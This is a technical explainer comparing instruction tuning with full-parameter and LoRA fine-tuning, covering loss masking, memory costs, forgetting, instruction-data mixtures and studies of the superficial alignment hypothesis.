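# Instruction tuning and full-parameter fine-tuning: what each changes in a pretrained model

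## Training data and trainable weights are separate choices

Instruction tuning and full-parameter fine-tuning are both ways to further train a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a desired response, such as a request to translate a sentence followed by the translation. Full-parameter fine-tuning lets training change all of the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to compute its output, whatever the training text. Instruction tuning is a choice of data and full-parameter fine-tuning is a choice of which weights to train, so one training run can be both, either one alone, or neither. The usual alternative to full-parameter fine-tuning is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set added to them.

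### Basic vocabulary

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it uses to compute the probability of each possible next token from the tokens before it. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of general text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been fine-tuned.

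The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. A gradient step moves the weights in a direction that should lower the loss, and the learning rate scales the size of the step. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a very common optimizer, smooths the gradients over recent steps and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. A batch is the set of examples used for one step, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data.

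*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gave instruction tuning its name. The researchers started with a Google base model that had 137 billion weights and was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and trained the model on them for 30,000 gradient steps, using batches of 8,192 tokens, a learning rate of 0.00003 and the Adafactor optimizer. That comes to about 246 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text.

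### Four combinations

The training objective itself shows that the two choices are independent. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the Microsoft paper that introduced the method, write full fine-tuning as a search for the weights Φ that maximise

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₍earlier₎)

Here x is a prompt, y is the desired response, yₜ is the token at position t of that response, and y₍earlier₎ denotes the response tokens before it. The sum also covers raw text, with x left empty. For LoRA, Hu and colleagues keep the same sum but search over a much smaller set of numbers, which determines the change from the pretrained weights. They call the method "agnostic to training objective". The training data determine which pairs are in the sum, and the choice of trainable weights determines which numbers the search can vary.

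The two ideas also have separate origins. Hu and colleagues published LoRA in June 2021 and tested it on single tasks, such as turning questions into database queries. Wei and colleagues published their mixture of instructions that September. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on human data with the architecture unchanged. Its training used example answers and also reinforcement learning, with human preferences between outputs as the reward.

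Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, ran all four combinations on one base model, Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. Their experiments on computer code were these:

| Training data | Every weight may change | Only a low-rank update may change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and response pairs | Full fine-tuning on Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K, 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers | LoRA on Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K, at ranks 16, 64 and 256 |
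| Raw text | Full fine-tuning on StarCoder-Python, up to 20 billion tokens of code from GitHub | LoRA on StarCoder-Python, at ranks 16, 64 and 256 |

They repeated the design for mathematics, with question and answer pairs from MetaMathQA and web pages from OpenWebMath.

In practice, certain kinds of training data tend to go with certain choices of trainable weights. According to Biderman and colleagues, training on raw text from a special domain mostly updates all the weights, while LoRA is commonly used for instruction tuning. A typical instruction-tuned model and a typical fully fine-tuned one may therefore differ in the kind of data, the amount of data and the trainable weights, so comparing them would not show which of these mattered.

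### The low-rank update

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that multiply the model's intermediate results. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W. Training changes A and B and leaves W frozen. BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A, so the update can act in at most r independent directions, where r is the rank. The user sets the scaling factor α, and dividing it by r keeps early updates about the same size at every rank.

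A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins training as an exact copy of the base model. On the first step only B changes, because the gradient for A is proportional to B. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, points out that changes in A have little effect while B is small, so the effective learning rate rises as B grows.

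A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a 7-billion-weight model, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of the original. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so at rank 256, the highest that Biderman and colleagues tried, it reaches 2,097,152, or 12.5%.

LoRA trains relatively few numbers, but every entry of W' can differ from the matching entry of W because BA is generally nonzero in every position. LoRA restricts the pattern of these changes, since they all come from the same two thin matrices. After training, a developer can add the scaled product BA to W and store the sum. The merged model has the same size and speed as a fully fine-tuned one.

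The user also chooses which matrices receive an update. Hu and colleagues adapted only those in the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and on GPT-3 they needed to train as little as 0.01% of the original number of weights. Biderman and colleagues describe adapting the matrices in all layers as the later best practice. Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion trainable numbers for rank 256 in all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, close to a tenth of the model. Because LoRA updates vary so widely in size, the rank and the adapted layers matter when interpreting any LoRA result.

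### Memory and computing cost

Running a model requires memory for its weights. Training a weight also requires memory for its gradient and for the values the optimizer tracks. Adam keeps two running averages per trained weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the memory needed to store them as a key motivation for LoRA. Thinking Machines notes that training often stores gradients and optimizer values in 32 bits (4 bytes) each, while a weight takes 2 bytes or fewer when the model is only being run.

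On those figures, training all of a 7-billion-weight model takes 98 GB: 14 GB for the weights, 28 GB for the gradients and 56 GB for the two averages. If LoRA instead trains 1% as many numbers, about 70 million, the frozen model still takes 14 GB, but the trainable part with its gradients and averages adds only about 1 GB. Both methods also need memory for the intermediate results of the computation, which these totals leave out. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a drop in memory from 1.2 TB with full fine-tuning to 350 GB with LoRA. The 175 billion weights alone account for 350 GB at 2 bytes each.

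Full-parameter fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task, while LoRA stores only an adapter, which is a pair of small matrices for each adapted layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, NVIDIA's *Customization Concepts* lists about 140 GB for the full copy and 100 to 500 MB for the adapter.

LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory, and sources disagree on whether it saves any. For a square matrix with N rows, full training takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the gradient of the matrix and adds 6Nr multiplications for the two small matrices. Thinking Machines concludes that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation, and for the matrix above at rank 16 the formula gives 67%. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues,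 2026) instead says that LoRA adds computation in training, most noticeably on a single GPU. The small matrices do add work, but skipping the gradient saves more at any ordinary rank. Hu and colleagues' measurements on GPT-3 also favour the lower count, with each GPU processing 43.1 tokens a second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning. Smaller setups may well benefit less, since training time depends on more than the number of multiplications.

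### Which update people use in 2026

Companies that sell fine-tuning tend to use low-rank updates. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a service built on LoRA, and Thinking Machines' *Tinker* offers LoRA but not full fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the "adapter size" that customers choose influences the number of trainable parameters. Amazon sells both LoRA and full fine-tuning for its Nova models, and AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends LoRA to customers who have very little data or want a cheap and simple update. Low-rank updates appeal to sellers partly because one server can hold a single copy of the base model and many customers' adapters.

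Providers still offer full fine-tuning, particularly for small open models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists 24 models. Nine allow only parameter-efficient tuning, ten allow only full fine-tuning and five allow both. All ten of the full-only models have 14 billion weights or fewer, which fits the memory argument. Size doesn't fully explain the split, though, because even the smallest Gemma 4 models allow only parameter-efficient tuning. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, which it closed to new customers in May 2026. It will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027.

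Less is public about how the leading developers instruction-tune their own models. They already have the hardware they used to train every weight during pretraining, and they need one finished model more than thousands of variants. They therefore have less reason to use LoRA and probably update all the weights by default.

### Forgetting, and two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Forgetting is a drop, after fine-tuning, in performance on tasks that the model could do before. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, define its severe form through the loss. Write L(θ, D) for the loss of model θ on dataset D. Fine-tuning has succeeded on its own terms if

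L(θ_tuned, D_tuning) < L(θ_base, D_tuning)

and the model has suffered catastrophic forgetting if

L(θ_tuned, D_OOD) ≫ L(θ_base, D_OOD)

where OOD stands for "out-of-distribution" and ≫ means "much greater than".

The phrase "out of distribution" has two meanings in this literature. Rofin and colleagues apply it to every task not directly related to instruction following, and they measure it with six tests of general ability. Much of this material may closely resemble the pretraining text and be out of distribution only relative to the fine-tuning set. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that others use the phrase for prompts that resemble the fine-tuning examples but differ in some respect. The tests by Wei and colleagues are close to this second meaning, although their term is "unseen tasks". To test whether their model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset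 of that type from the instruction mixture, along with the closely related paraphrase datasets, and then gave the model the task as an instruction.

Confusing the choice of training data with the choice of trainable weights can make compatible findings look contradictory. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning substantially improved their large model on unseen tasks. Rofin and colleagues found that it always lowered the out-of-distribution score of their four 1-billion-weight models. The two studies used models of different sizes, but they also measured different things. A model can get better at following unfamiliar instructions while getting worse at abilities that its fine-tuning never used. From here on, an "out-of-distribution prompt" is a prompt unlike those in the fine-tuning data, and a loss of general ability counts as forgetting.

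A model whose weights hardly move will keep its old abilities but learn little, so measuring forgetting alone would favor a training run that did nothing. Researchers therefore look at the learning-forgetting trade-off, which is how much old performance a model loses for a given gain on the new task. Biderman and colleagues measured learning by scores on programming problems or school mathematics, and forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. They plotted one against the other for runs of different lengths. Rofin and colleagues instead control for learning by comparing models at the same fine-tuning loss. Both designs can distinguish a method that forgets less because it learned less from one that forgets less at the same level of learning. Comparing methods after an equal number of epochs can't make this distinction, because one method may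 have learned faster.

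## How supervised fine-tuning trains a model to answer instructions

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it to example answers. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests.

### The chat template and the loss mask

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that pairs the instruction "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with a response that begins "Tiramisu is made by". Training software first puts the pair into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where each speaker's text begins. The paper's template contains, in order, a beginning-of-sequence token, a user marker, the instruction, an assistant marker, the response and an end-of-sequence token. When someone later uses the model, the software lays out the new request in the same way, stops after the assistant marker and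 lets the model generate the response.

The wording of the markers seems to matter little. Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B, and their conclusions held. Newer templates have more parts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a place for the definitions of tools the model may call and a separate role for the text those tools return.

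The software also builds a loss mask, a list with a 1 for each token that counts toward the loss and a 0 for each token that doesn't. Usually, the instruction and the markers before the response get zeros, and the response and the end-of-sequence token get ones. *CODEBLOCK* (2026) explains that tokens with a zero stay in the context, so the instruction still influences every prediction in the response.

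*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking the prompt: computing a loss on it wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts. For conversations with several turns, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some developers compute the loss only on the final assistant turn, while others include every assistant turn and mask only the user's.

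### The loss

In the forward pass, the model processes the whole row of tokens at once. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The context for each prediction is the example's own text. Even if the model gave "Tiramisu" a very low probability as the first word, the prediction of the second word still starts from "Tiramisu". For one instruction x and response y, the loss is Hu and colleagues' objective with the sign reversed:

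L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍earlier₎)

Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02:

| Probability of the target token | Loss | Share of the total | Gradient on the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 10% | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 33% | −0.90 |
| 0.02 | 3.912 | 57% | −0.98 |

The losses add up to 6.908, so the mean is 2.303. The token with probability 0.02 contributes more than the other two together.

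Developers usually average the loss over all the response tokens in a batch, so a 500-token answer has fifty times the weight of a 10-token answer. The number of examples of a task is therefore a poor guide to how much that task shapes the model. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-first language model whose training data, for the released version, was allocated by supervised tokens, with about a fifth of them going to translation.

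### The gradient and alternative wordings

The log probability of the target is its own score minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating the loss gives a simple gradient on the scores, which Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use to compare different training losses:

- for the target token, pₖ − 1
- for every other token, pₖ

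A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the target's score and lowers every other score. The gradient on the target's score is larger for less likely targets, but its size never exceeds 1. In the example above, the token with probability 0.02 has almost six times the loss of the token with probability 0.5 but only about twice the gradient.

The downward push falls mostly on the tokens to which the model gave high probability. Suppose the example continues "Tiramisu is made", and the model gave "made" a probability of 0.1 and "prepared" 0.6. The loss does not distinguish an equally good wording from a mistake, so the gradient on "prepared" is 0.6, two thirds of the total downward push, even though "Tiramisu is prepared" would have been just as good an answer.

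This matters less if the data contain both wordings. Over many examples with the same context, the average gradient on a word's logit is the word's predicted probability minus its actual frequency, so it is zero once the two match. But a long context almost never occurs twice in a fine-tuning set, and most instructions come with only one response. Training on such data for several epochs therefore pushes the model to assign too much probability to one person's phrasing.

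Some researchers weaken the push on unlikely tokens by multiplying each token's loss by the model's own probability for it. In the example, this would reverse the order, with a push of about 0.02 for the 0.02 token and 0.25 for the 0.5 token. The drawback, as Xie and colleagues point out, is that a low probability can mean either an arbitrary wording or something the model hasn't learned but should. Their own method gives part of the target probability to tokens that have high probability under a teacher model, and it did best in all ten combinations of reasoning data and model that they tried. Unlike standard fine-tuning, it needs a teacher model.

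Backpropagation then carries the gradient from the scores back through the network, and the optimizer updates the trainable weights. Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA start with identical outputs, so the gradient with respect to the scores is the same for both on the first step.

### What the model has to learn

Nothing in particular leads a base model to treat an instruction as a request. On the web, a line asking for a recipe may well come from a list of similar lines, and a question about a trip may start a longer forum post. The table compares continuations of that kind with answers from instruction data. The tiramisu row comes from Hewitt and colleagues. The Paris request and answer are a training example from *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024), but the continuation is invented.

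| Text so far | Plausible continuation by a base model | Answer by a tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me a recipe for tiramisu." | "Give me a recipe for cake." | "Tiramisu is made by ..." |
| "I'm heading to Paris soon! Could you help me plan a 3-day itinerary?" | "It's my first time in France and I'll have my parents with me." | "I'd love to help you plan your 3-day Paris itinerary!" |

Both of the base model's continuations are reasonable predictions of web text. Fine-tuning has to make an answer the most likely text after the assistant marker and teach the model the form expected of an answer. When An and colleagues asked a tuned Llama model for common topics in computer science job interviews, it produced a numbered list with a short explanation of each topic.

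The model must also learn to stop, so the end-of-sequence token has to count toward the loss. Hewitt and colleagues showed how much stopping matters by changing a base model's output probabilities with three handwritten rules and no training. The rules gradually raised the probability of the end-of-sequence token, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, for instance by making template symbols less likely. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests, another language model picked the better of two answers, one from the base model and one from an instruction-tuned version of it. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with all three. Removing the end-of-sequence rule lowered the figure to 10.4%, a bigger drop than removing either of the other rules caused.

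A win rate of 24.4% is well short of the 50% that would mean equal quality, so the rules don't replace training. But the result suggests that much of the difference between continuing text and answering instructions is fairly simple, which fits the finding that about 1,000 examples can be enough to train a model to answer.

### A current instruction mixture

Dolci Instruct SFT, which Ettinger and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released with their Olmo 3 models, is one of the larger open mixtures. It has 2,152,112 prompts:

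| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other reasoning with checkable answers | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Programming | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| FLAN tasks, tables and fixed answers | 95,050 | 4.4% |

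The largest source of chat prompts is WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The FLAN tasks go back to work by Wei and colleagues, whose 2021 mixture consisted entirely of this kind of data. It makes up about 4% of the current mixture. Other language models wrote many of the responses. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1, which may affect forgetting.

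To choose the proportions, they fine-tuned an older Olmo model on 100,000 general examples and then added one type of data at a time. Most additions helped in one area and hurt in another. Adding precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, from 61.7 to 74.1, but lowered a programming score from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding mathematics raised the score on a set of competition problems from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval to 54.0. Adding WildChat data raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2 with little change on most other tests. Instruction tuning can therefore have quite different effects depending on the instructions used.

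Training settings vary considerably between studies. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on this mixture for two epochs with a learning rate of 0.00008. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same data on a closely related model, also for two epochs, but with a learning rate of 0.000025 and batches of about a million tokens. The data came to 3.4 billion tokens including the masked ones, less than a thousandth of the pretraining text. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on the institute's earlier mixture, which has 939,344 examples according to *CausalMix* (2026), with a learning rate of 0.000005 and batches of 128 examples.

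Olmo 3 also shows that a "base model" may already have trained on instruction data before fine-tuning begins. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included such data in a late stage of pretraining. They then started instruction tuning from a model they had fine-tuned on long reasoning texts, which raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8.

### Training on the instruction as well

Masking the instruction is a convention, and a few studies have tested whether it helps. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual mask with a loss that includes the instruction tokens and leaves out only the template markers, using Llama-2-7B and seven instruction sets.

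Training on instruction tokens raised the average score over 18 standard language tasks on all seven datasets, by 0.49 to 2.46 points. Most of this gain came from reducing the damage done by tuning, since the untuned model scored 49.32 and only one of the seven models trained on instruction tokens scored higher. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against an older OpenAI model roughly doubled for two datasets, from 4.42% to 9.78% and from 5.12% to 10.10%. For LIMA, a dataset of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the win rate barely changed, from 33.06% to 32.94%.

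Shi and colleagues found that training on instructions as well as responses helped most when the instructions were long and the answers short, or when there were few examples. They think this is because it reduces overfitting. A short answer gives the model few tokens to learn from, so it quickly memorises them, and training on the instruction tokens slows this down. Their results on LIMA fit this explanation. Compared with a model trained only on responses, the model trained on both had a higher loss on response tokens in the training data (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower one in new data (1.17 against 1.32). They recommend the method for such cases and don't propose it as a general replacement for training only on responses.

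In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt and response tokens separate weights from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, and trained 525 models covering five base models and three datasets. The usual loss, with weight 0 on the prompt and 1 on the response, never had the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Full weight on both, as in Shi and colleagues' approach, had the best score in only one. The best weights beat the usual loss by 6.55% on average.

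That figure probably overstates what a developer would gain. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the improvement, and the best of 35 will usually beat any one fixed setting by luck alone. More than half of the 15 gains were under 3%. In one case, Mistral-7B on the largest dataset, the best setting still gave the prompt no weight and only reduced the weight on the response, for a gain of 1.57%. With Adam or a similar optimizer, multiplying the whole loss by a constant should make almost no difference, so a gain of that size may well be noise. The six gains of 10% to 20% are harder to attribute to chance.

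The two studies also disagree about when instruction tokens help. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight was higher when responses were long relative to the prompts, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues found. But Chatterjee and colleagues' correlation rests on only three datasets, so Shi and colleagues' evidence is better on this point.

Chatterjee and colleagues' most useful finding may be that, after ordinary response-only training, their models gave lower probabilities to the prompts than the base models had. Masking the instruction out of the loss doesn't protect the model's ability to predict instructions, because the same weights predict both instructions and responses.

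Most developers still mask the instruction, leaving it out of the loss. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an exception, an 8-billion-weight model that learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. During fine-tuning, its developers hid tokens in both the instruction and the response. For models that predict the next token, masking the instruction seems a reasonable default, though including it in the loss may be worth trying when the answers are short or there are few examples.

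### What usually follows

Supervised fine-tuning is normally the first of several post-training stages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often comes next. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning follows. The model generates its own answers, and training favours those that earn a reward, for instance when a program confirms the result of a calculation. Lambert and colleagues, Ettinger and colleagues, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) all describe training in this order.

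Rofin and colleagues explain that supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning because, without it, a model may rarely produce anything that earns a reliable reward, or may reason in unreadable text. But this step isn't strictly necessary. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, although that base model had already been trained on instruction data.

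Lambert and colleagues' scores for their largest model, with 405 billion weights, show what each stage added:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without safety tests | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

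Preference training greatly raised the score for open-ended answers but lowered the mathematics score, which reinforcement learning then raised above its earlier level. Recall of facts barely changed. Comparing a released chat model with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages, and only a checkpoint saved right after supervised fine-tuning can isolate the effect of the instruction data.

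## How much instruction data adds to pretraining

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples can turn a base model into one that answers requests. Those examples contain very little of what the model uses in its answers, so the rest must come from pretraining. Chunting Zhou and colleagues generalized this in 2023 as the superficial alignment hypothesis, in the paper that introduced the LIMA dataset. The hypothesis is that knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment (training a base model to act as an assistant) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*).

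The superficial alignment hypothesis combines three claims, and each could be true or false separately. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) lists them: all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, later training mostly teaches style and no new abilities, and a few examples are enough to reach the model's best performance on a task. People on both sides often use evidence about one claim to argue about another.

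### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model needs to see instructions during tuning. They replaced every instruction in LIMA with an empty string and trained on the answers, a method they call response tuning. They changed all the weights of two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, and trained each final version five times. They then used AlpacaEval to compare the results with models tuned on the complete LIMA pairs.

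The response-tuned Llama model won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The instructions added only a little, so fine-tuning doesn't have to teach a model to respond to a recipe request with a recipe.

Some LIMA answers begin by restating the question, which could have hinted at the missing instructions. Hewitt and colleagues found 99 such answers among the 1,030 and had GPT-4 rewrite them. The OLMo win rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

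A base model that can already match answers to instructions still has to have some reason for not answering. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it prefers the right answer to a wrong one but gives an even higher probability to text that isn't an answer. To test the first half of this, they took pairs of examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers, and checked how often

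p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is the answer to some other instruction. Guessing would give 50%. The inequality held in 80.4% of cases for the base Llama model and 77.4% after instruction tuning, and in 74.5% and 74.3% for OLMo. Tuning did not improve the matching, so better matching can't explain why the tuned models follow instructions. The scores may even understate the ability, because a long response has a low total probability whatever the instruction, and some of the failures probably come from length.

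An and colleagues repeated the experiment on four newer models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores each frozen weight in 4 bits. Human evaluators accepted 84% of responses from a response-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion weights and 90% from one with 9 billion. The effect therefore appears with both full-parameter and low-rank updates.

The comparison also helps show what the instructions contribute. On a test that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. One request asked for exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets. The instruction-tuned model did this, while the response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and added a demand for a brief explanation. Training on instruction-response pairs seems to make a model follow such details more closely.

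An and colleagues also added refusals to the training answers, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models refused harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on pairs. Each refusal explained the safety rule behind it, so the training data did include information about what counts as harmful. But the models never saw which requests the refusals answered, so they probably relied on pretraining to recognise requests that broke the rules.

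### Narrow tasks and handwritten rules

Response tuning still trains a model on good answers across many subjects. Hewitt and colleagues removed that variety by training all the weights on a single narrow task. The table gives win rates against the LIMA-tuned model.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
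| School mathematics (GSM) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When Hewitt and colleagues asked how the US states got their names, the model tuned on poems answered in ordinary prose. The model tuned on chess replied with a list of moves, as it did to almost every prompt. They suspect this is partly because chess games nearly always open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of an answer very predictable.

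These results show that a model can learn to answer general requests without examples of general answers. Such examples clearly help, though, since none of the narrow datasets came close to the 43% that response tuning reached.

The three handwritten rules that raised a base model's win rate to 24.4% go a step further, because they involve no training. Their effect on the probability of a next word w after the text x is

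p_new(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x))

where r is the sum of the scores the rules give to w. A word that has already appeared gets −1.5, which multiplies its weight by 0.22. The word "should" gets −6, because base models often used it when refusing a request for no good reason. The score of the end-of-sequence token grows steadily with the length of the response and reaches +15 at 250 tokens.

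None of this gives the model any information about the content of a request, yet the win rate is about the same as for the best narrow dataset on Llama. But Hewitt and colleagues chose the scores by hand after trying them on 56 other requests, so the rules contain some human knowledge of how base models go wrong. The answers were also not very good. Of the three examples they print, Hewitt and colleagues call only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

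One objection to all these experiments is that the base models may already have trained on instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues could not exclude this for Llama-2, whose pretraining data are not public. They included OLMo-7B-Feb2024 because its developers had not intentionally added any instruction data, and the results were similar. Ordinary web text still contains many questions followed by answers, and An and colleagues suggest that a model could learn the pattern from sources such as Stack Exchange threads. That would support the hypothesis, because the model would still have learned the pattern in pretraining. The objection is stronger for newer models such as Olmo 3, whose developers deliberately mixed instruction data into late pretraining. If such a model needs very little fine-tuning, that is weak evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary text.

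### Comparing models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the effects of tuning on each token of a response. They had a tuned model write a full response to a request, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response up to that point, and checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

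Across 1,000 requests to Llama-2-7B-chat, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Llama-2-chat had also gone through reinforcement learning, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. But Lin and colleagues found few shifted tokens in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct too, which had gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

The shifted tokens were mostly words that set an answer's tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal. Facts tended to appear at unshifted positions. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, for example, both the base and tuned models ranked "Chihuahua" first. Lin and colleagues note that the base model could write such an answer fluently once given an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The".

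They also measured the KL divergence at each position, which expresses how far the tuned model's probabilities P differ from the base model's probabilities Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w))

The sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. If the tuned model gives "Thank" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.01, that token adds 0.9 × log 90, or about 4.05. The divergence was highest at the start of a response and fell as the response went on, presumably because the longer text gave the base model more evidence of what kind of document it was continuing.

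Lin and colleagues put a system prompt and three carefully styled example answers before each request to a base model. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B base models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat in GPT-4's ratings.

The token counts can make tuning look less important than it is. The base model makes each prediction after text that the tuned model wrote, so it benefits from every earlier correction. In a 300-token answer, 22.3% is about 67 tokens where the base model would have chosen differently, and any one of them might have sent it off course. Hewitt and colleagues make a related point about chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could be very hard to work out which of the others to change. Their own rules suggest that this isn't so hard for instruction following, but in mathematics a single wrong digit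 can ruin the answer.

### What a change of style leaves out

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from other changes by limiting where in the network a change could occur. They started with a base Llama-2 model and trained only an addition to its output layer, the last matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The training minimised the KL divergence from Llama-2-chat's predictions. Because all the earlier layers stayed frozen, the model could learn to choose different words but couldn't change how it processed the text before that choice. For the 7-billion-weight model the results were:

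| Test | Base model | Tuned on LIMA | New output layer only | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in school mathematics | 3.7% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 3.84 | 4.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety. Across this model and the 13-billion-weight version, it also reproduced 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. LIMA made the harm score worse, perhaps because a model that has learned to answer requests also answers harmful ones.

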